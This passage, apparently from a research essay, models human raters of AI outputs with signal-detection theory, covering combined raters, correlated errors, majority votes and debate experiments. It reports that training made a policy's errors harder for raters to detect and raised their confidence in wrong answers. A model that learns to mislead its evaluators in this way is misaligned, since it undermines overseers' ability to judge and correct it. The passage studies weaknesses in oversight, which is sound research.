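If the rater's d′ is 1 and the assistant's is 2, then with a neutral criterion the rater alone would be 69% accurate, the assistant alone 84%, and the best combination of the two 87%. Compared with always following the assistant, the rater would gain three percentage points by weighing its advice correctly and lose fifteen by ignoring it. This may be why Recchia and colleagues' participants did no better than the model they were checking.

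More time per verdict helps if it makes a rater's evidence less noisy, but the developer then gets fewer verdicts. Suppose four times as much time doubles d′, as it would if the noise averaged out. When d′ is small, the information in a verdict is roughly proportional to d′². Each verdict would carry about four times as much information, but the developer would get a quarter as many, so the total would stay about the same. Extra time helps more when it lets the rater do something new, such as run a full set of tests.

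Long reviews and online research can fail to correct a rater's mistakes, or even reinforce them. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and still missed many bugs. The researchers mainly blamed reviews with too few comments, followed by contractors' gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

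Experts are more likely to have the missing knowledge. By the same d′² rule, an expert whose sensitivity is twice an ordinary rater's gives as much information as four ordinary raters with independent errors. But this advantage may shrink as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people alone, and concluded that the participants had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. Expertise may not keep the criterion steady either, since professionals' and novices' criteria shifted similarly when targets became rare.

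Fresh labels help a reward model learn about the current policy's errors only if raters can see those errors. In the programming task by Wen and colleagues, the estimated d′ fell from 0.94 to 0.35 during training, so a new verdict on the trained policy would give only about a seventh as much information as one on the starting policy. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, the estimated d′ after training was negative. If that estimate is right, fresh labels from the same people would train a reward model to prefer wrong answers, and collecting more labels would make it learn that preference more reliably.

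### Combining raters

Averaging several raters' evidence reduces the noise that is specific to each of them. If n raters have the same d′, and the noise in their evidence has a correlation of ρ between any two of them, then

combined d′ = d′ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

Five independent raters, each with a d′ of 1, would have a combined d′ of 2.24. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the combined d′ would be 1.51, and adding more raters could not raise it above 1.83. Screening out inconsistent annotators doesn't raise this limit if the remaining ones share the same errors.

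Majority votes can make a shared error worse. Suppose each rater has a 60% chance of approving a certain kind of convincing mistake. A majority of five raters would approve it 68% of the time, and a majority of 25 would do so 85% of the time. The reward model would then receive more consistent labels in favour of the mistake. Adding votes can't reveal a cue that misleads the whole group, but stress tests that change style and keep content could.

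Khan and colleagues found that combining human verdicts on debates raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, with the best results from weighting votes by confidence. Five fully independent judges with 88% accuracy would together reach nearly 99%, so most of the human judges' mistakes did not coincide. However, there were only 47 questions, and the researchers don't know how much of the gain came from differences between judges and how much from differences in the debaters' performance. Combining repeated verdicts from an AI judge improved accuracy by four points for debate but lowered it slightly for consultancy.

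The benefit was smaller in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. After the debate, individuals were right 61.3% of the time, majority votes 62.5% and confidence-weighted votes 65.3%. A majority vote among three independent people with the individuals' accuracy would be right about 67% of the time. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after. Among panels of three copies of the same AI model, requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. In panels of seven that combined different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

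Weighting votes by confidence works only if people are less sure when they are wrong. Carro and colleagues' participants were right 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, but they were that confident in only 28% of their verdicts. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training the model made people more confident in their mistakes, so confidence weighting would give those mistakes more influence.

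AI assistants can also share the policy's errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model compared two attempts to repair a faulty answer, only one of which had succeeded. It picked the successful repair 87.7% of the time when it could fix the fault without help, but 72.2% of the time when it needed a user's feedback. An assistant built on the same model as the policy may therefore be least useful for errors that the policy can't correct alone. For those errors, a developer would do better to give raters information from another source, such as test results or reports from users who tried the answer.
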